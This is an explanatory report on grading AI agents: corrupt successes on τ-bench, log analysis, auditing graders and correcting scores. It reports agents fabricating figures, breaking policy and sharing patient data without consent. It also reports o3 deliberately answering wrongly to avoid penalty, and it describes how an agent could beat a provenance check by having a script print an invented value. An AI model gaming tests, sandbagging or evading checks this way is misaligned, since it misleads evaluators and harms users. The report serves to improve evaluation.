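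### Results on τ-bench

Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench, with four runs per task. GPT-5 was the LLM judge for all six checks. The corrupt share below is the proportion of successes that failed at least one check.

| Domain and model | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share | pass^4, before → after gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 → 0.24 |
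| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 → 0.03 |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 → 0.04 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 → 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 → 0.02 |

On retail tasks, Mistral has a higher plain success rate than Kimi but a lower one after gating. GPT-5 leads throughout, but it completed only 24% of retail tasks cleanly in all four runs. Gating barely lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in four runs, from 0.92 to 0.87. GPT-5 could therefore follow the rules on most tasks but didn't do so reliably.

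The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labelled corrupt and confirmed 124 of them (95%), so false alarms explain little of the drop in the airline scores. Missed violations are a bigger uncertainty because this check did not cover the passing runs that the judge cleared. There were about 165 of these, based on the roughly 296 passes implied by the success rates for 50 airline tasks with four runs of each. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, and any leniency towards itself would have led it to clear runs that contained violations.

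The gate also gives every violation the same weight. Mistral told one customer that a total was $282 when the tool results implied $542, and Kimi gave a departure time six hours too early. But the judge also marked a Kimi run as corrupt because the agent said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future versions.

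Faults in the benchmark may have added to the count. Four of Mistral's 14 execution errors involved the simulated customer ending the conversation, which left the agent no turn to act. A separate audit of τ-bench's airline tasks, described below, found nine where the expected actions conflict with the written policy. An agent might have to break the policy to pass such a task. If the version that Cao and colleagues used had the same faults, some of the corrupt successes they counted were unavoidable.

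### How common corrupt success is elsewhere

All three models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). Claude Opus 5 completed the most runs, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in 14% of the runs it completed. The most common failure was acting without a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent.

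Other studies find far fewer corrupt successes. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), 10 of 189 successful runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks broke a rule, even without a filter to block forbidden actions. According to *NOMOS* (2026), one reason is that a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the ordinary grader already fails the run. A gate on forbidden changes therefore catches little that the grader misses.

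The gate used by Cao and colleagues catches more because it also checks what the agent tells the customer, which the database does not record. In the airline cases they read, the agent's statements accounted for 54% of errors for GPT-5, 67% for Kimi and 69% for Mistral. The range from 27% to 78% therefore depends on which checks are used as well as on the agents, and it does not apply to other benchmarks.

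### Matching a reference path

The simplest way to grade a trajectory is to compare it with a known good one. This works when only one sequence of steps is acceptable, but most agent tasks allow several. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on a single reference path, which penalises legitimate alternatives. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path.

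More flexible versions still reward runs for resembling a reference. *AgentLens* (2026) scores coding runs from 0 to 100 to find those that passed by luck. Only 15% of the score is for visiting the reference states in any order. The rest depends at least partly on order and timing, including 30% for steady forward progress. Backtracking and blind retries lower that part of the score, so an agent that tests an idea, finds it wrong and goes back could lose points for sensible work.

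*Search-P1* (2026), a method for training search agents, ignores order. If the reference has R steps and the agent covers n of them in a total of a actions, the score is

$$S_{\text{ref}} = \frac{n}{R} \cdot \frac{n}{a}$$

Suppose the reference for the sales report has four steps: read the files, add up the sales, draw the chart and write the report. An agent that does all four and then makes four extra checks scores 4/4 × 4/8 = 0.5, so the extra checks halve its score. *Search-P1* reduces this penalty by also scoring how well the agent carried out its own plan and keeping the higher of the two scores. If the agent had planned all eight actions and carried them out, this second score would equal the rating of its plan, which could be close to 1.

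### Checking required steps

An evaluator can list what every acceptable run must and must not do, without prescribing an exact sequence of steps. The company could require the agent to open all twelve files, in any order and with any tool, before it writes a total. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks the log of tool calls against rules of this kind, which cover required steps and their order. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares each run with a list of forbidden calls and counts a clean success only if the agent finished the task without making any of them.

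Such rules are easy to apply and explain, but a run can satisfy them all and still be wrong. On tasks with nested loops, agents in *AgentLTL* followed the rules well but often got the wrong answer. Large models tended to give correct answers without the required steps. The paper attributes many of these cases to models relying on memory when doing the work properly became laborious, which may also explain the token count.

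A check can also follow values instead of steps. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) traces each value in a correct answer to the output of a command the agent ran, the agent's input or text the agent typed by hand, or finds no origin for it. A run counts as "gamed" if a value was typed by hand or has no origin, the task required a computation, and a majority of three LLM votes agrees. On Agents' Last Exam, 1 of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol counted as gamed.

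Sediqin and colleagues also tested what their check misses. They planted the right answer in runs the check had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs where the value had no visible origin, but only 2 of 45 where executed code had written the value. An agent could therefore get past the check by making up a number and having a script output it.

### Reading whole logs

The third method is to read the entire trajectory with a question in mind. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. The table compares it with the other two methods on four ways of doing the sales task, assuming all twelve files are readable.

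| What the agent does | Path matching | Required-step check | Careful reading of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the files from December to January | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Loads all twelve files with one command | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Opens every file as expected, then types in an invented total | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Opens only eleven files and guesses the rest | Fail | Fail | Fail |

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects problems that evaluators found by analysing logs. Some problems inflated scores. One agent that was meant to reproduce a scientific figure read text files instead of running the required scripts, and others looked up the future version of a program in its version history. Other problems lowered scores. On a cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python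 packages. In another evaluation, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly on purpose, so its wrong answers were not evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, such as checking a score or finding dangerous actions.
2. Confirm that the logs contain everything needed, including the agent's full instructions.
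3. Write a rubric for the behaviour and compare its labels with human judgments on runs that nobody used to develop it.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. If agents exploit the test only in runs that fail anyway, the exploits don't inflate the score.

They tried this on the airline tasks of τ-bench with 13 models. They looked first at tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where more capable agents did worse. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine conflicts with the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight faults in the database or grading. Leaving out those tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

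Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understated the agents' ability by nearly half. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the excluded tasks was about 1.6%, so removing them was bound to almost double the result. The higher figure would reflect performance on a repaired benchmark only if the agents did as well on the repaired tasks as on the other 25. In addition, the rubric covered only failed runs, so it could find false fails but not false passes.

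On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but a company choosing a customer-service agent would want to know about a difference like this.

In this study, LLM judges did well as a first filter but less well as the final authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96% of the faulty tasks that the researchers had identified by hand, and GPT-5 found 92%. But 27% of Sonnet's warnings and 34% of GPT-5's were about tasks that the researchers considered sound. People disagreed too. A team at Amazon had audited the same 50 tasks and reached a different verdict from the researchers on 9 of them.

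### Objections to grading the process

Grading the process can penalize good solutions that the evaluator didn't foresee. This common objection is a strong argument against path matching, but it also applies to checks on results. In *Permission Denied*, one Terminal-Bench task was to build the database program SQLite. The restrictions blocked the usual installation folder, so agents built the program in their own workspace. The grader checked only the usual folder, and all 36 runs failed. When Davidovich and colleagues changed the grader to accept the workspace as well, 29 passed.

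Cao and colleagues describe a similar conflict on τ-bench. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered a new booking for $186, which the rules allow. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The expected end state was an unchanged database, so the run passed, but it would have failed if the agent had made the booking. In this case, reading the log would have been a fairer way to grade the agent than checking the end state.

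A good process can also lead to a wrong result. The agent in run C may have opened every readable file, disclosed the gap and made one addition error. The product formula handles this correctly, because U is 0 when the result is wrong, regardless of the other checks. Points for good steps can help a developer find out what went wrong, but if they could make up for a wrong result, the score would no longer measure success.

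Logs can be incomplete or misleading. About 35% of the runs in *Permission Denied* had truncated logs, and for the agent running Grok 4.5, only 213 of 801 logs were complete. A truncated log can show that an agent took a step but not that it skipped one. A check for missing steps has to treat runs with truncated logs as undecided, or it will fail agents for having long trajectories.

Reviewers can't detect some violations even from a complete log. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests requests that look harmless but break a company rule because of facts the agent never sees. Five models broke the rule in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. These runs are unsafe, but it would be unfair to count them as dishonest.

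An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its tool calls. In the run with the wrong departure time, Kimi converted the time correctly in its reasoning and then gave the customer a different one. A model can also consider deceiving the evaluator and then answer honestly. Reasoning can help explain an action, but a grader should base its verdict on the recorded calls, the tools' responses and the messages to the user.

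Reading logs takes time and money, and long trajectories can contain millions of tokens. Kirgis and colleagues argue that it still costs less than running more tests, because a judge reads the log only a few times, while an agent processes its growing context at every step. Human review is the expensive part, but it can be limited to a random sample. If 5% of passing runs contain a certain fault, a reviewer who reads 60 of them has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95^60), and must then recognise it. An LLM judge can read the rest, but it needs the tool responses as well as the agent's messages, because confident claims of success tend to mislead judges.

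Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work there. For example, an agent that remembered 79586 would be no help with a company's own dataset. They are answering the objection that only results matter, so an agent that finds an unforeseen shortcut has shown another ability. Their argument doesn't justify every process rule, though. An agent shouldn't lose points for a shortcut that would also work for the customer, such as loading twelve files with one command.

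### When the process should decide the score

A process check should be able to turn a pass into a fail when the agent causes harm that a good result doesn't undo. In *BABA-Bench*, for example, agents shared patients' information without consent 584 times. The check should also determine whether a run passes when the score is meant to show an ability that the result doesn't prove, as with the token count. If the agent exploited the test, the evaluator has to choose how to treat the run, as with any other cheating.

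Before using such a gate, the evaluator should confirm that the agent knew the rule and could have finished the task without breaking it. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, eight models made up to four runs each at 644 tasks. On 35 of those tasks (5.4%), at least one model finished the task but never without a violation. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, 71 of 570 successful training runs on another benchmark, AgentDojo, broke a rule, but in 26 of those the forbidden action was the change the user had requested. A gate on such tasks would fail runs because of a contradiction in the benchmark. The evaluator should also hand-check some of the runs that pass the process check, since it may have missed violations in them.

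Other process measures should be reported separately from the score, including the number of steps, their order, similarity to a reference path, and verdicts from any judge whose error rate nobody has measured. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), a dataset for robot planning, reports separately whether an agent reached the right place and how closely it followed the reference path, so a valid detour lowers only the second number. Sediqin and colleagues likewise leave the benchmark's score unchanged and publish their findings next to it. Only 76 of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench cleared all four of their checks, but the most common reason for failing was that repeated runs gave different results, which a single combined score would have hidden.

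Here too, comparing scores with and without a gate shows how much the gate matters. *AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts a success as valid only if none of the agent's forbidden changes took effect. Success rates with and without this condition never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, so its readers can largely ignore the distinction. In *BABA-Bench*, the success rate was 46.7% without the gate and 33.8% with it, and the ranking of the models depended on which rate was used.

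The choice also depends on what the recipient needs. Suppose the August file is readable and the agent hands in the right total but copied it from a colleague's draft without opening the monthly files. The manager has a correct report, so a note beside the pass is enough. The accountant wanted an independent check of the colleague's figure, so for the accountant the run is a failure.

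## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the reported score

Whichever standard the company chooses, its grader will misapply it in some runs. An evaluator can have people check a sample of the graded runs to estimate how often this happens, then use the estimate to correct the published score.

### Auditing a sample of runs

Suppose the company has made 1,000 runs, five at each of 200 reporting tasks, and its grader passed 600 of them. An audit has five steps:

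1. Draw 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails at random.
2. Shuffle the 200 runs together and hide the grader's verdicts and the agent's name.
3. Have at least two people judge each run separately against the written success standard, using the trajectory and the source files.
4. Measure how often the people agree, then settle their disagreements by discussion or majority vote.
5. Calculate the share of wrong verdicts among the passes and among the fails.

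If 12 of the 100 sampled passes are wrong, an estimated 12% of all passes are false, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 20%. The reported pass rate is 60%, so true passes make up about 53% of all runs (0.60 × 0.88), with an interval of 48% to 56%. If 5 of the 100 sampled fails were really successes, false fails add 2 percentage points (0.40 × 0.05). The true success rate is then about 55%, with an interval of roughly 50% to 59%. The table scales both samples up to all 1,000 runs.

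| | Met the standard | Did not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 528 | 72 | 600 |
| Grader failed | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 548 | 452 | 1,000 |

These intervals assume that the sampled runs are independent, but runs of the same task often share an error, which makes the real uncertainty larger. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single comparisons. An evaluator can resample whole tasks in the same way.

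Sampling passes and fails separately ensures there are enough of each to check. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers (96%). A judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them 86% of the time. The LLM judge passed only seven answers, one of them wrongly, so the share of its passes that are wrong could be anywhere from about 3% to 51%.

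Hiding the verdicts matters because people tend to go along with a verdict they can see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its own labelling form had this problem because it displayed the judge's verdict. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit with the same weakness, for coding benchmarks built from Meta's own code. Engineers who could read the grader's reasoning rated 40 of 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails, and most were wrong because the grader required details that the task description had left out. The engineers found no false passes, but they might have found some if they had judged the patches blind.

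### Measuring agreement between people

Human graders also make mistakes. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students judged each of 931 runs, and pairs agreed on 88.4% of the verdicts. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each student was wrong about 6% of the time. A perfect grader would then appear to be wrong about 6% of the time when checked against one student. A majority vote of three would reduce the error rate to about 1%, but it wouldn't help if all three misread the standard in the same way. Reviewers can be much less consistent than these students, as METR's maintainers were.

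Agreement figures should allow for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two fixed raters, is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For the 50 answers, two raters who each passed 14% at random would agree 76% of the time, so the observed 96% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.83. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such measure. He chose the papers by hand, so the share may not apply to the whole field. For panels whose members change, he recommends Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. He proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether an agent is deployed.

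### Deriving the correction

The audit estimates the true success rate for only one set of runs. To correct a later score without a new audit, the evaluator needs the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of successful runs it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of unsuccessful runs it fails. In the company's table, sensitivity is 528/548, or 96%, and specificity is 380/452, or 84%. The grader therefore passes 16% of unsuccessful runs, which is a different measure from the 12% of its passes that are false.

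The evaluator has to scale up the two samples before calculating these rates. If the evaluator used the raw counts from the 200 audited runs, specificity would be 95/107, or 89%, and the correction below would give a true rate of 58% instead of 55%.

If θ is the true success rate and p the observed pass rate, then

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term is the share of runs that are true passes, and the second is the share that are false passes. Solving for θ gives

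$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and calculates an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. The table uses a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The intervals assume 500 graded runs, plus 100 known successes and 100 known failures for measuring the grader's error rates.

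| Observed pass rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67% | 59% to 75% | 10% |
| 25% | 7% | 0% to 16% | 75% |

The same grader produces a nearly correct score for the stronger agent but a badly wrong one for the weaker agent. An agent that never succeeded would still score 20%, because the grader passes one failure in five. With these error rates, the observed score is too high when the true success rate is below 80% and too low when it is above 80%.

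A strict grader can also understate success. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use images and tools, the most conservative LLM judge passed 32 of the 44 runs that people judged successful and 2 of the 56 that they judged failures. This gave a success rate of 34%, compared with 44% according to people.

The interval depends on how many labels support each rate. If the evaluator has n graded runs, m₁ known successes and m₀ known failures, and writes a for sensitivity and b for specificity, the standard error is approximately

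$$\frac{1}{a+b-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_1}}$$

When the true rate is low, θ² is tiny and the uncertainty about specificity matters most, so the evaluator should label more failures than successes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The formula is unreliable when it has too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* based one specificity estimate on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out below zero. The formula also fails when a grader reports no faults. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of deployed transaction agents, the LLM judge caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns and reported no faults in one batch. Correcting for a judge that catches a fifth of faults multiplies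 its reported fault rate by about five, which leaves a rate of zero unchanged. Even if 5% of runs had a fault, such a judge would flag none in a sample of 100 about 37% of the time.

### Measuring error rates for each agent

A grader's sensitivity and specificity can be measured once and reused for every agent only if the grader has the same error rates on each agent's work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with two models answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. He summarises a judge by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information.

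| Judge and subject | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one of them produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler also found in simulations that, when a judge is weak and its error rates differ enough between models, a shared correction can be further from the truth than the raw scores. He recommends measuring J for each model before sharing error rates. If J clearly differs between models, the evaluator shouldn't share them, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

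These were small models answering single questions, and none had been trained against the judge that graded it. An agent trained against its grader is likely to be a harder case, because the training rewards false passes just as it rewards true ones. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 40% of runs, and its grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The observed rate is 50%, which the formula corrects to 40%. Training then makes the agent's failures more convincing, which lowers the specificity to 0.60, while the true success rate stays at 40%. The observed rate rises to 62%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 56%, which is 16 points too high. A new audit of the grader after training would reveal the drop in specificity.

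### Combining human and judge labels

If an LLM judge has graded thousands of runs and people have graded only a few hundred, an evaluator can combine the two. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts with the judge's pass rate on the runs that people have not labelled and subtracts the judge's average error on the runs they have. *PPI++* starts with the human pass rate instead and adjusts it by a multiple, λ, of the difference between the judge's two pass rates:

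$$\theta = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge rate, unlabelled runs} - \text{judge rate, labelled runs})$$

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator can choose the value in between that makes the estimate most precise.

In an invented example, the judge passes 60% of 2,000 unlabelled runs, and both the judge and people grade a separate set of 200 randomly chosen runs. Of those 200, both pass 102, the judge alone passes 22, the people alone pass 8, and both fail 68. The judge's pass rate on the 200 runs is 62% and the people's is 55%.

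| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 60.0% | ±2.1 points, ignoring its bias |
| Human labels alone | 55.0% | ±6.9 points |
| Correction formula | 52.1% | ±7.9 points |
| PPI | 53.0% | ±5.7 points |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.65 | 53.7% | ±5.1 points |

The judge's labels make the 200 human labels about as informative as 360 would be alone. The correction formula gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than the formula in large samples. They also show that, for pass/fail grades, the best version of PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to estimating the success rate separately among the judge's passes and fails, then taking a weighted average. The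 company's audit used this method, so its estimate needs no further correction.

PPI requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the runs being scored. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if, for example, people labelled runs from easier tasks. The correction formula is still valid in that case if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI is therefore better for a new audit of the runs being scored, while the formula is better for reusing older labels from the same agent.

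Neither method can make up for a poor judge. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, used gpt-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, as a judge. It passed so many wrong answers that even large numbers of its labels couldn't replace a modest number of human ones.

### Validating an LLM judge

Developers often test a judge on examples whose correct grade they know. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. Its LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades 109 criteria. The researchers made two spreadsheets for each criterion, one that clearly met it and one with a deliberate violation. The judge graded all 218 spreadsheets three times, and 98.2% of its 654 verdicts were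 correct. It wrongly reported a violation in 1 of 327 verdicts on clean spreadsheets and missed the violation in 11 of 327 on flawed ones (3.4%).

Judges do worse on agents' real work than on constructed cases. When experts graded 12 spreadsheets made by agents, the judge agreed with 96.4% of their 1,152 verdicts but missed 11.1% of the violations. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop on MiniWeb, a benchmark of simulated websites. Its constructed cases were human demonstrations, shortened versions of them, and runs in which nothing happened. People then audited 120 real runs, which were sampled according to the graders' verdicts and weighted to represent the full set.

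| Grader | Accuracy on constructed cases | Accuracy on real runs |
|---|---|---|
| MBABench-2.0, LLM judge | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| MiniWeb, LLM judge | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| MiniWeb, program | 98.9% | 88.9% |

The error rates used to correct a score should come from real runs, which probably contain more borderline cases than constructed examples. Constructed examples can still show which criteria a judge misapplies. Even on real runs, a judge with high average accuracy can be weak on one type of error, such as the false completion claims that older judges accepted.

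On real spreadsheets, the MBABench-2.0 judge reported a violation for 1.82% of the criteria that experts considered met, so a perfect spreadsheet would pass all 109 criteria only about 14% of the time (0.9818^109). Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow a few reported violations at each level of importance, which raises its chance of passing to 94.6%, but they still require every final calculation to be correct. Because the judge also misses real violations, they describe the pass rate, which was 16% for the best agent, as an upper bound on the share of acceptable spreadsheets.

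Evaluators can also test a grader by repeating the grading. On two coding benchmarks, Shahidi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade the agents' work twice, and the two sets of verdicts agreed well (0.81 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa). When the agents repeated their tasks, up to one in six verdicts flipped between identical runs, although this repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores. A judge from a different model family, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the agents about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did but ranked them in the same order, so the evaluator has to reset any pass threshold when the judge changes. The choice of judge mattered less on MBABench-2.0. Claude Fable 5.1 scored the spreadsheets 1.9 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol did, ranked the three agents identically, and showed no sign of favouring the agent based on its own model.

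Grading each run several times and taking a majority vote removes random errors but not repeated ones. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two gradings by the same judge differed on 3.3% of 941 decisions, and each differed from a human on about 3.5%. If every decision was a yes or no, about half of the errors in one grading also appeared in the other. A majority vote would leave most of these shared errors in place.

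### What a single run hides

Even a perfect grader gives a misleading picture if the agent has had only one attempt at each task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research and file handling. They measure outcome consistency by taking the share of passes on each task, p̂, and averaging

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

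over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs pass or all five fail, 0.36 if four have the same result, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Consistency was low for every model, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to changes and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Some models did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, so testing with a single wording can also hide failures. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each. Its consistency measure gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails, so readers also need the success rate.

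Newer models still have this problem on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try. The questions started from ones that at least one model had answered wrongly in earlier tests, so the drop may be smaller on ordinary questions. They also don't involve tools or long sequences of actions, which give an agent more chances to go wrong.

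On a single task, chance can outweigh the difference between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Identical runs typically varied by more than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each combination. A benchmark with many tasks needs fewer runs of each task. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, they cite an estimate of about 9 runs per task to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

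False passes inflate pass@k even more than the success rate. With a specificity of 0.80 and independent errors, an agent that always failed would have a reported pass@5 of 67% (1 − 0.80^5). The correction formula for the success rate doesn't apply to pass@k or pass^k. Correcting those requires human labels for several runs of the same task, because a grader often repeats its error on a task.

### What to report with a score

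Readers can interpret a success rate only if they know how the evaluator produced it. The table gives an example for the company's 1,000 runs, and its new figures are invented.

| Item | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Success standard | Written for the manager: the total is correct for the months with data, and the report discloses any gap |
| Agent and grader | Exact versions of the model, harness and grading program, including the LLM judge's model and instructions |
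| Share of runs graded | 1,000 of 1,020; outages stopped the other 20, which have no score |
| Success rate | 60% observed, about 55% after the audit (50% to 59%) |
| Grader's errors | 12% of passes were false (7% to 20%) and 5% of fails were false (2% to 11%), based on 100 of each; the two raters' kappa was 0.81 |
| Fabricated results | Count as failures; the grader had passed 3 of them among the 100 sampled passes |
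| Cheating runs | Count as failures; reviewers found none in the 100 sampled passes, so the true share could be as high as about 4% |
| Repeated runs | Five per task; the observed success rate ranged from 57% to 63%, and pass^5 was 38% |

How a report treats rule-breaking runs can matter even when they are rare. In the flight-delay study, only 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, but they included the seven highest scores. A company that picked the program with the best score would therefore have chosen one that broke its rules. Removing the 10 runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the differences between the averages.

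Even a legitimate repair to a grader can change a ranking. After τ²-bench's maintainers corrected and announced faults in its grader, Liu regraded the banking runs on the leaderboard, and one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Applying newer grading criteria to 800 older airline runs changed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Liu recommends that leaderboards keep the grader's version constant and publish the differences whenever they regrade old runs.
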